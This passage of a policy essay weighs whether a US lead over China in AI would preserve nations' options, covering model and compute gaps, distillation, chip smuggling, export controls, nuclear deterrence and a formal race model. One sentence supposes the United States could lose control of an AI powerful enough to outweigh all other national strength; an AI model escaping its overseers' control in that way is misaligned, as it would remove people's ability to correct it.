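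Pettit thinks people can keep control over things that others do for them. He agrees with Sen that unconscious patients keep some control over their treatment if the doctors have to follow their known wishes. By analogy, an ally without a frontier model could still have a secure say over how the leader uses AI if the leader had to respect its wishes and would face serious consequences for ignoring them.

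### A monopolist, a stalemate and a closed door

If one country controlled all advanced AI and let everyone else use it as they pleased, other countries would have many valuable options but control none of them. One could object that this lack of control hardly matters if the monopolist is reliable. If it allows the smaller state the order worth 12, with a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing permission and leaving it with 2, the smaller state's expected value is still 11. Many governments would accept that risk in return for good AI and military protection.

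But the calculation treats the 10 per cent as fixed, while the smaller state would know that it could rise. That state would have good reason to vote with the monopolist, buy from its companies and keep quiet about its abuses, and the 11 doesn't account for any of this. Similarly, *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, a paper on dominant states, warns that calling a powerful state benevolent because others largely consent to its leadership can play down the coercion that remains.

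Applied strictly, though, Pettit's test would leave nobody with any options. Even the United States needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and Chinese rare earths. Pettit accepts that independence from others' favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for them to impose their will. In AI, the degree depends largely on how much a supplier would lose by withdrawing access and how quickly the buyer could find a substitute. Chinese companies now depend on Washington's goodwill to rent large amounts of advanced computing power abroad, and on the goodwill of both Washington and Beijing to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

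A stalemate between equals would protect each rival from the other's orders. Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that individuals can be free from domination only if nations are equally powerful or if a global sovereign protects the weak from the strong. Two evenly matched superpowers would not meet the first condition, which applies to all nations. They could still coerce smaller countries, separately or by agreement.

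The two rivals would also lose options if each could veto any international order. Neither could bring about A or B, even if both preferred one of them to the stalemate. They may learn which one is better and be unable to act on it. A stalemate can therefore last for years without giving either side much option value, except over matters each side can still settle at home. It may still be the best outcome available if the alternative is permanent subjection to the other side.

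Protecting one option nearly always closes another. Laws against kidnapping take options away from kidnappers, and few people count this as a loss of freedom worth worrying about. So the fact that a democratic lead would close some futures for China isn't a sufficient objection to it. If the lead closes China's option to coerce other countries, those countries have good reason to want that. But the same data centre could help plan a blockade or design medicines, so a rule that denies China the chips denies it both uses.

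Supporters of the chip controls might reply that an authoritarian government has no claim to have its options kept open. Pettit, in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, wants everyone to belong to a free people whose members are not themselves dominated, and subjects of an authoritarian state are dominated at home. But *The Domination of States* (2016) argues that dominating any state, representative or not, also dominates its people, because it interferes with their basic power to decide how they are governed. On this view, an outside power cannot justify its domination by promising to make individuals freer, since they would still be subject to its will.

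That seems too strict if the outside power is preventing something like mass imprisonment, but it points to a gap in the case for a lead. Chinese citizens do not gain a vote when Moonshot loses access to chips. They might benefit if the shortage makes surveillance harder, as American officials hoped when they introduced the chip controls, but that needs separate evidence.

### Who holds the options

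A lead could affect the options of at least seven groups, and the same policy can protect one group's options while removing another's.

| Holder | An option that a lead could affect | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| The leading government | Slowing down to make AI safer | A rival that catches up |
| Its citizens | Replacing a government that misuses AI | That government, or the companies that run the models |
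| Allied states | Refusing to follow the leader's policy | The leader |
| The rival state | Building its own frontier models | The leader and its allies |
| The rival state's people | Changing how they are governed | Their own government, or a foreign power that dominates it |
| Nonaligned states | Dealing with both sides | Either side |
| Later generations | Undoing decisions made today | People alive now |

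The worked example describes the first row, where the argument for a lead is strongest. In most of the other rows, the leader itself is one of the actors that could take the option away. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join his coalition, and he would welcome less like-minded countries that are prepared to meet its standards. A nonaligned state could gain a good deal by joining, but its access to AI would then depend on those standards and on who can change them.

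Later generations cannot choose yet, and nobody can ask them what they will want. Economists have studied this problem in conservation. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to preserve things, and that under certain conditions it has the same effect as discounting future benefits less heavily. By the same reasoning, people today should be reluctant to build an AI order that their descendants cannot change, even one that almost everybody now likes. A leading government could refrain from building one for the sake of later generations, but it could change its mind at any time, and those generations, who have the most to lose, could not object.

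## How large the lead is and how it can be lost

A government that wants to use its lead to wait and learn can wait only as long as the lead lasts. The United States could be ahead of China in the ability of its best models, in computing power, in how widely people and companies at home use AI, or in how many foreigners use its products. At the end of 2026 it was clearly ahead in models and computing power. The evidence on use at home and abroad is mixed, and China is well ahead in some of the things that adoption depends on, such as electricity and factories.

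### Months behind in model ability

Most estimates of the lead measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's American level, which is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips and talent. If Chinese developers moved at half the American speed, a backward-looking gap of seven months would mean a forward-looking gap of 14. Anyone planning a pause needs the forward-looking figure but will usually have to use the backward-looking one.

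Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored about 145 in September 2025, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored about 147, which suggests a gap of at least five months. But the gap for a single model is too uncertain to state to the nearest month. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 153, and the top of that range is above the score of a model OpenAI released in December.

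In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States, relying mainly on Epoch's work. Its author would add about two months to that gap because Epoch dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese developers seem to rush to release theirs.

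NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solve which tasks. On CAISI's scale, the odds of solving a given task were about 12 times higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than for DeepSeek's model.

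On DeepSeek's own tests, its model appeared only about two months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more trust, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, because it committed to its tests in advance and some of them were not public. Developers can prepare for public tests. On a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78.

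The same pair of results helps explain why some reports say the gap has almost gone. When the best models score nearly full marks, a follower can be within a few points of them and still months behind. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6 per cent performance gap in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found it largely closed.

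The lead probably did narrow somewhat up to the summer, though. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The lead may have started to widen again since then. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could end up nine months behind. A lead of six to nine months fits most of this evidence.

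### Why estimates of the compute lead differ

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1. Anthropic cites 11 to 1, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, says about 16 to 1. These ratios are hard to compare because they count different things.

Anthropic's figure assumes tighter American controls but is still lower than the figure 80,000 Hours gives for the present, so the underlying studies must differ in more than their assumptions about policy. The 16 to 1 ratio comes from the Institute for Progress. ChinaTalk describes it as comparing the top American developers with the Chinese ones, including compute the Chinese developers rent abroad, whereas 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries as a whole. Parrack also compares one leading American developer with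 a Chinese counterpart and gets a ratio of only about 3.5 to 1.

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The ratio of what the two countries can use is much smaller because China gets so many American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027.

These differences matter less than they seem to. The Institute for Progress estimates, based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, it adds about three and a quarter months.

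| Ratio | What it compares | Lead implied by the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | The two countries' AI compute (Parrack) | 10 months |
| 11 to 1 | American compute and that of China's AI sector, after tighter controls (Anthropic) | 11 months |
| 16 to 1 | Compute in use, including what China rents abroad (ChinaTalk) | 13 months |
| 50 to 1 | Computing power that each country makes (80,000 Hours) | 18 months, if China had to rely on its own chips |

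By this rule, American developers could give up half their compute and lose only about three months. But the rule is based on past progress and may change as AI systems do more of the research. Parrack expects extra compute to speed up research more than it has in the past. He estimates that a developer with 3.5 times a rival's compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because each additional experiment or AI researcher helps less than the one before.

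### Adoption at home and distribution abroad

Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. He also said that China's manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice as large as America's, which could leave it better placed to use capable AI. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's AI+ Initiative aims to put AI to use in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices.

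These advantages and plans don't show how much people use AI. Usage figures mostly favour American companies. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But many of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States, so the comparison is a poor measure of domestic adoption.

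China's advantage abroad is that most of its developers give away their best models, which many people use, including in the United States. These models are also often cheap to run. NIST found that DeepSeek's model cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Anthropic says that businesses still use these models less than closed ones, and that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

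A lead in models matters less if, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), countries gain more power from spreading a major technology through the whole economy than from inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and the skills to use them across many industries, and it became the leading economic power. Such changes took decades, so if AI spreads in the same way, a seven-month lead in models would make little difference.

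Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It calls intelligence, meaning the ability of the best models, the most important front of the competition. It expects new abilities to cause the largest shifts in power and to lead people to adopt a country's AI. It thinks a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely.

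The disagreement is largely about how fast industries can adopt AI. In Ding's cases, adoption depended on training many engineers to adapt a technology to each industry. If AI systems can do much of that work, adoption may be faster than in those cases. If they can't, Anthropic is probably overrating a few months' lead at the frontier. Compute matters either way, because a country needs it to run models as well as to train them. Parrack estimates that even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

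### How a lead leaks

ChinaTalk uses the cycling term *drafting* for the progress a follower makes more easily because the leader has gone first. It estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports a similar figure from Chhabra, who said in July that the American lead could have been a year to 18 months without distillation.

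**Distillation.** A developer trying to distil a rival's model needs that model's answers to millions of questions and, ideally, the reasoning behind them. According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba alone of making 151 million exchanges.

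The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation saves China about 6.5 months, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for this is scarce. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven and that most distillation is fairly harmless work, such as cleaning up existing data. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) correctly calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique, and American developers use it too, but this doesn't affect how many months it saves China.

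CNAS (2026) points out that a developer distilling another model can target particular skills by choosing what to ask it. Heavy distillation should therefore leave Chinese models close behind in some skills and far behind in others, which roughly matches the evidence. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax, which concentrated on getting models to write software on their own, the skill in which ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent in a British and American test of breaking into software, against 76 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot may have put less work into that skill, however, so the pattern is only suggestive.

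American developers now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways around it. A model that writes software has to send its code and commands to the user's computer, where a distiller can record them and run tests to see which work. Big Chinese companies may have less need to distil because they have plenty of their own data, as Interconnected argued in July.

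80,000 Hours describes smugglers who replaced the Nvidia labels on advanced chips with those of a made-up brand. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Enforcement can help. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

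Renting servers abroad is a larger channel, and it was legal until November 2026. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet to the 300 servers they had rented there could have taken months.

The new American licensing rule for rentals applies above the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It exempts systems that recommend products and posts to users. The rule covers chips already installed in data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. But officials will review applications case by case, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so the effect will depend on how many they approve.

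**Stolen weights.** Distillation copies some of a model's abilities, but a thief who got its weights would have the whole model. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing weights or the methods behind the models. He cites a 2024 RAND finding that developers were not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, so the United States would keep its lead in compute.

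**Published research and loose talk.** Knowledge spreads when researchers publish papers, change jobs and gossip. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something can be done helps followers a great deal. They also save money, because the data and practice tasks that leading developers buy at a high price are often much cheaper a few months later.

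### Whether export controls hold the lead

Export controls can slow only the leaks that involve chips, but China lacks chips most. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called computing power China's biggest disadvantage and said American developers had 10 to 100 times as much. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look good. The United States and the Netherlands have kept the most advanced lithography machines from China since 2019, and American rules have barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024. Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips this year.

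The opposing argument is that controls protect Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips. Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market is consistent with this argument. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued for selling China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology, which would also make Nvidia a lot of money. Scarcity may also have encouraged frugal engineering, since Bloomberg Intelligence finds that Chinese developers take a leaner approach than American ones. But American developers can copy any efficiency improvements that Chinese developers publish and apply them to far more compute.

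Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip-industry programmes years before the controls and that they have not closed the gap. Beijing has also in effect blocked purchases of the H200, which is a stronger reason to doubt that more American sales would keep China dependent.

The controls have probably lengthened the American lead so far, but they have probably also given Beijing a stronger motive to do without American chips. Both effects can continue for years. The controls are therefore a much safer basis for a strategy that needs the lead to last until 2028 than for one that needs it to last until 2040.

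### What a delay would cost

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its developers stop making progress for six months. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, the lead shrinks to one month. If half of their speed came from drafting and they lose that half, they cover only three months' worth of progress and the lead shrinks to four. In general,

remaining lead = L − D × (1 − d)

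where L is the lead at the start, D is the length of the delay, and d is the share of the rival's speed that comes from drafting.

| Length of the delay | Lead left if the rival keeps full speed | Lead left if drafting supplied half its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 12 months | 5 months behind | 1 month |
| 24 months | 17 months behind | 5 months behind |

Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment work. Taking one year would use up almost the whole lead even in the better column, and taking two would lose it in both.

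The better column assumes drafting stops the day the delay begins, which is unlikely. A developer seven months behind still has up to seven months of American work left to copy, so it could maintain nearly full speed for much of a six-month delay. The arithmetic also assumes China does not make up the loss with more chips or better research of its own, and that nobody steals model weights.

The half-speed figure is also an assumption. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes half of the gap, not that it supplies half of China's speed. If that estimate is right, China without distillation would drop back to about 13 months behind and then keep pace, whereas a rival moving at half speed would fall further behind every month.

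ChinaTalk also considers measures short of a complete halt by American developers. One is to limit their compute or their use of AI to do research, which it expects would shrink the lead considerably but not eliminate it. Another is to let them keep building but hold each new model back longer for testing. Chinese developers would then have only older models to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. But holding models back would not slow the growth of dangerous abilities inside the companies.

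An unreleased model can still be stolen. If China stole the weights of the best American models during a delay, any lead in model ability would fall to roughly zero, however long the delay was. Parrack therefore counts extra time for American developers to improve their security as a benefit of a slowdown.

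## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

The value of a six-to-nine-month lead depends on what a government could do with it. Most proponents of a democratic lead believe it could become a *decisive advantage*, meaning enough superiority to impose terms on a rival, even one with nuclear weapons. Much of the danger they see in a Chinese lead and much of the value they see in an American one depend on this belief.

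### From better models to better armed forces

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion in which a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones. The leader would then put billions of these systems to work as scientists and engineers, many of them designing weapons. Once they had solved robotics, machines could do the physical work too, and the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. Its factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner also thinks the leader might not need the factories if its AI could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking.

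Many AI experts find the scientific part of this plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But AI experts have no special knowledge of how long it takes to take a missile from design into service. Rendall and his co-authors point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

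Whether a lead in AI would be economically decisive depends on how long the rival takes to begin a similar boom. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 5. After ten years the first is more than eight times as large. But if the second also starts growing at 30 per cent after one year, the first stays only about 24 per cent larger. A short lead would therefore produce industrial dominance only if growth kept accelerating or if the leader used its head start to hold the rival back.

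### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that better technology can be decisive is the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the American-led coalition had 292 dead and Iraq had at least 20,000. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. It still lost more than 3,000 tanks, while the coalition lost 31. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, stealth and tank sights that worked at night.

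A lead of one to three years in AI would matter as much only if AI enormously sped up progress in military technology. The table shows how many years of progress at the ordinary speed each lead would equal.

| Lead in AI | Progress 5 times faster | 10 times faster | 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 years | 6 years | 18 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 2 years | 10 years | 20 years | 60 years |
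| 3 years | 15 years | 30 years | 90 years |

A century of progress in less than a decade, as Aschenbrenner describes, would be a little over ten times the ordinary pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would roughly match the coalition's lead, but a lead of one year would not. A seven-month lead would match it only if progress were 34 to 51 times faster than the ordinary pace.

Even these figures understate the difference between the coalition's lead and a lead in AI, because the coalition's weapons were already in service and its crews knew how to use them. A lead in AI would at first be a lead in weapon designs. If a new weapon took three years to build and deploy, a rival seven months behind would have a similar design long before the leader could use the weapon in a war.

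The Gulf War is also weak evidence that a technological lead lets a country impose terms on its rivals. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years after the coalition drove his army out of Kuwait. The coalition had chosen not to march on Baghdad, but the United States has also failed in wars where it tried harder. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the United States had unquestioned technological dominance over its opponents in Vietnam and over the Taliban, and lost to both.

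### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A country deters nuclear attack mainly through its *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in AI would probably be enough to eliminate a rival's second-strike capability. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that gets through.

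*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

V is the value of the prize, I the cost of attacking, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate. If D is 100 and I is 1, an attack is worthwhile only if V is at least 102 when π is 50 per cent, about 12 when it is 90 per cent, and about 2 when it is 99 per cent. AI could therefore weaken deterrence a good deal without making a first strike certain to work. The paper goes further and assumes that the loser of a race to AGI would have no second strike at all, which Aschenbrenner's critics deny.

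Missile submarines are the hardest targets. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "transparent ocean" in which AI reveals where they are. AI would most plausibly do this by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, and satellites that look for surface wakes.

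Satellites alone probably could not keep track of submarines. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, says that radar can detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions and that lasers can find a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. An attacker would still need underwater drones to follow the submarines continuously, and present drones are not good enough. The defender could also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy cites Stefanick (2025), who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years.

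The attacker also has to find all of the submarines. Suppose a country has ten at sea and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one decoy could fool every sensor, which would make the outcome even harder to predict.

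**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting and move when satellites are least likely to see them. AI is a greater threat to these launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at spotting a known type of truck in that much data. Even a rough location helps an attacker, who can bombard the whole area.

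But the defender has cheap remedies. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who wrote about AI and deterrence with Winter-Levy for Foreign Affairs, suggests covering more roads with netting and building decoy trucks. A country far from the frontier of AI could do either.

An attacker that failed to destroy all of its enemy's missiles would need missile defences to shoot down the rest. It would have less than half an hour to tell the real warheads from decoys and hit them as they travelled at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says American officials have discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

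Pimpale argues that AI could make interceptors cheap. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the spending contest, but would win it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. He thinks AI could cut prices by something like this much by the mid-2030s, because office work accounts for so much of the cost of aerospace hardware.

Pimpale predicts that AI will cut costs about tenfold, but the example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale argues that much of this could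 get cheaper too, since the price of many parts mostly reflects design and testing, but the cost of materials and factory work would remain.

He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival less than a year behind would probably get similar savings before the leader could put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, and could spend that money on more missiles and decoys.

**Command systems.** An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, so hacking is more plausible. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike", according to The Washington Times (2025), meaning one that stops a rival from retaliating by cyber means. Stopping every nuclear launch would be much harder. British submarines carry sealed letters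 from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead.

### Testing, deployment and time

An attacker could not rehearse a strike on a rival's nuclear forces. Testing malware on the rival's nuclear command system might start the war the attacker was preparing for, and a model of the system would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about it. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe a report that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president who believed it would still have to order a huge nuclear attack on that basis.

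The political scientist James Fearon concludes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, largely because neither could be tested. He argues that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage therefore could not safely invade a nuclear peer.

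Some nuclear strategists would reply that an imperfect strike could still be useful. If AI let the United States destroy 295 of 300 enemy weapons, the remaining five might destroy a few cities, and the strategists see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. American policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way. Most academic specialists think even a few surviving weapons would deter an attack, because no plausible gain is worth losing several cities. They seem right about a deliberate attack in peacetime, but a leader who believed nuclear war was about to start anyway might well strike.

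Slow institutions can hurt the defender as well. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries generally take a very long time to change their strategic defences, so AI might find weaknesses faster than countries can fix them. Winter-Levy accepts that this could leave countries dangerously vulnerable for a time. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. A rival would notice tens of thousands of new interceptors in orbit and could respond, but it might not notice that American computers had become much better at analysing existing data.

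Nuclear deterrence would probably survive a lead of a few months. A lead of several years combined with very rapid progress would threaten it more, especially if the rival did not know how far behind it was.

### How a small advantage could become domination

Amodei wrote in September that Chinese AI projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would do this. Somebody still has to build the drones, train units to use them and get them to the war. He thinks the question should always be about a particular capability, such as a cyberattack that American systems cannot detect, counter or recover from. It matters whether that capability works outside a test and whether a country can deploy it widely. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country that alone has superintelligence to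 the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes that paper for never explaining precisely how this would upset the balance of power.

Armed forces tend to be slow to adopt new technology, much as industries were in the cases Ding studied. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* identifies the difficulty of fully validating AI systems as a key obstacle to their adoption by the American military. China's armed forces have similar problems. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from journals linked to the Chinese military. The writers worried about scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. Journal articles may not reflect what Chinese units do, but these give little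 reason to think that a country with better AI models would quickly have better weapons.

Cyberattack is the main exception, because an attacker can use new software without building a factory. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal there, until the other side fixed its weaknesses. To turn that temporary advantage into lasting domination, the leader would have to use it to achieve something the victim could not undo.

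### A dilemma for the option argument

If a lead in AI is not decisive, a Chinese lead would close fewer options than proponents claim. The United States could still refuse Chinese demands on anything it considered vital, as much weaker nuclear powers refuse American demands now. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes.

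If a lead in AI is decisive, an American lead would give Washington power that no other state could check. Rendall and his co-authors describe such a change as a move from anarchy, in which states have no ruler above them, to hierarchy. Other countries would then have no options in the sense used here, even if Washington treated them generously.

The dilemma applies less clearly to countries without nuclear weapons. A lead too small to threaten China's deterrent could still let the United States overwhelm such a country, as it overwhelmed Iraq in 1991, and a Chinese lead could let China overwhelm one of its neighbours. Those neighbours have good reason to fear a Chinese lead even if it would never be decisive against the United States. Whether an American lead would protect them depends on whether the United States would risk nuclear war for them, and having better AI models does not mean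 it would.

Proponents could accept the dilemma and argue that a democracy would use decisive power better than a dictatorship. They can point out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable argument about who should hold such power, though it depends partly on whether American institutions could still restrain the government. But it does not show that the lead keeps everyone's options open. Bauschard also asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. If the United States lost control, the lead would have closed its own options as well as everyone else's.

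### Whether a lead can deter without dominating

Proponents could escape the dilemma if some leads were large enough to stop China from gaining a decisive advantage but too small to give one to the United States. If a lead became decisive at 24 months, for example, an American lead of 12 months would protect the United States while leaving China able to defend its vital interests. The present situation may be similar, since the American lead has not enabled Washington to dictate to Beijing.

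Nobody knows how long a lead would have to be to be decisive, and the threshold would probably move. If progress became ten times faster, a 12-month lead would amount to ten years of progress at the ordinary speed, so a lead could become decisive without getting any longer. Players in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage. Beijing would have to make the same judgement about an American lead with less information, and it might act on its fears.

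Deterrence may not require a lead. Bauschard thinks democracies need enough capability to defend themselves, which is a lower standard than being well ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing counters to AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win a race. They argue that this would give leaders the most options in the long run, whatever path AI takes. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) likewise advises the American military to use AI for deception, resistance to cyberattack and large numbers of weapons.

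This approach suits the option argument better than an overwhelming lead does, because each side can protect its own deterrent without threatening the other's. A country far behind in AI might still be unable to afford the necessary defences, so democracies would have reason to stay close to the frontier. The United States would have to give up some of what a large lead offers, such as the ability to track every Chinese submarine and shoot down every Chinese missile. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellites and interceptors but doubts that a country in the lead would sign one. The United States is already pursuing both satellites and interceptors, and the first of its new radar satellites is due to launch in 2028.

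## When a lead makes the leader more careful: models of a race

A lead too short to disarm a rival could still be worth having if it let the leader take more care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this might happen when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

### How a lead turns into caution

In the model, each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

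Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking gains it nothing as long as s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so

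leader's safety = min(1, Δ / e)

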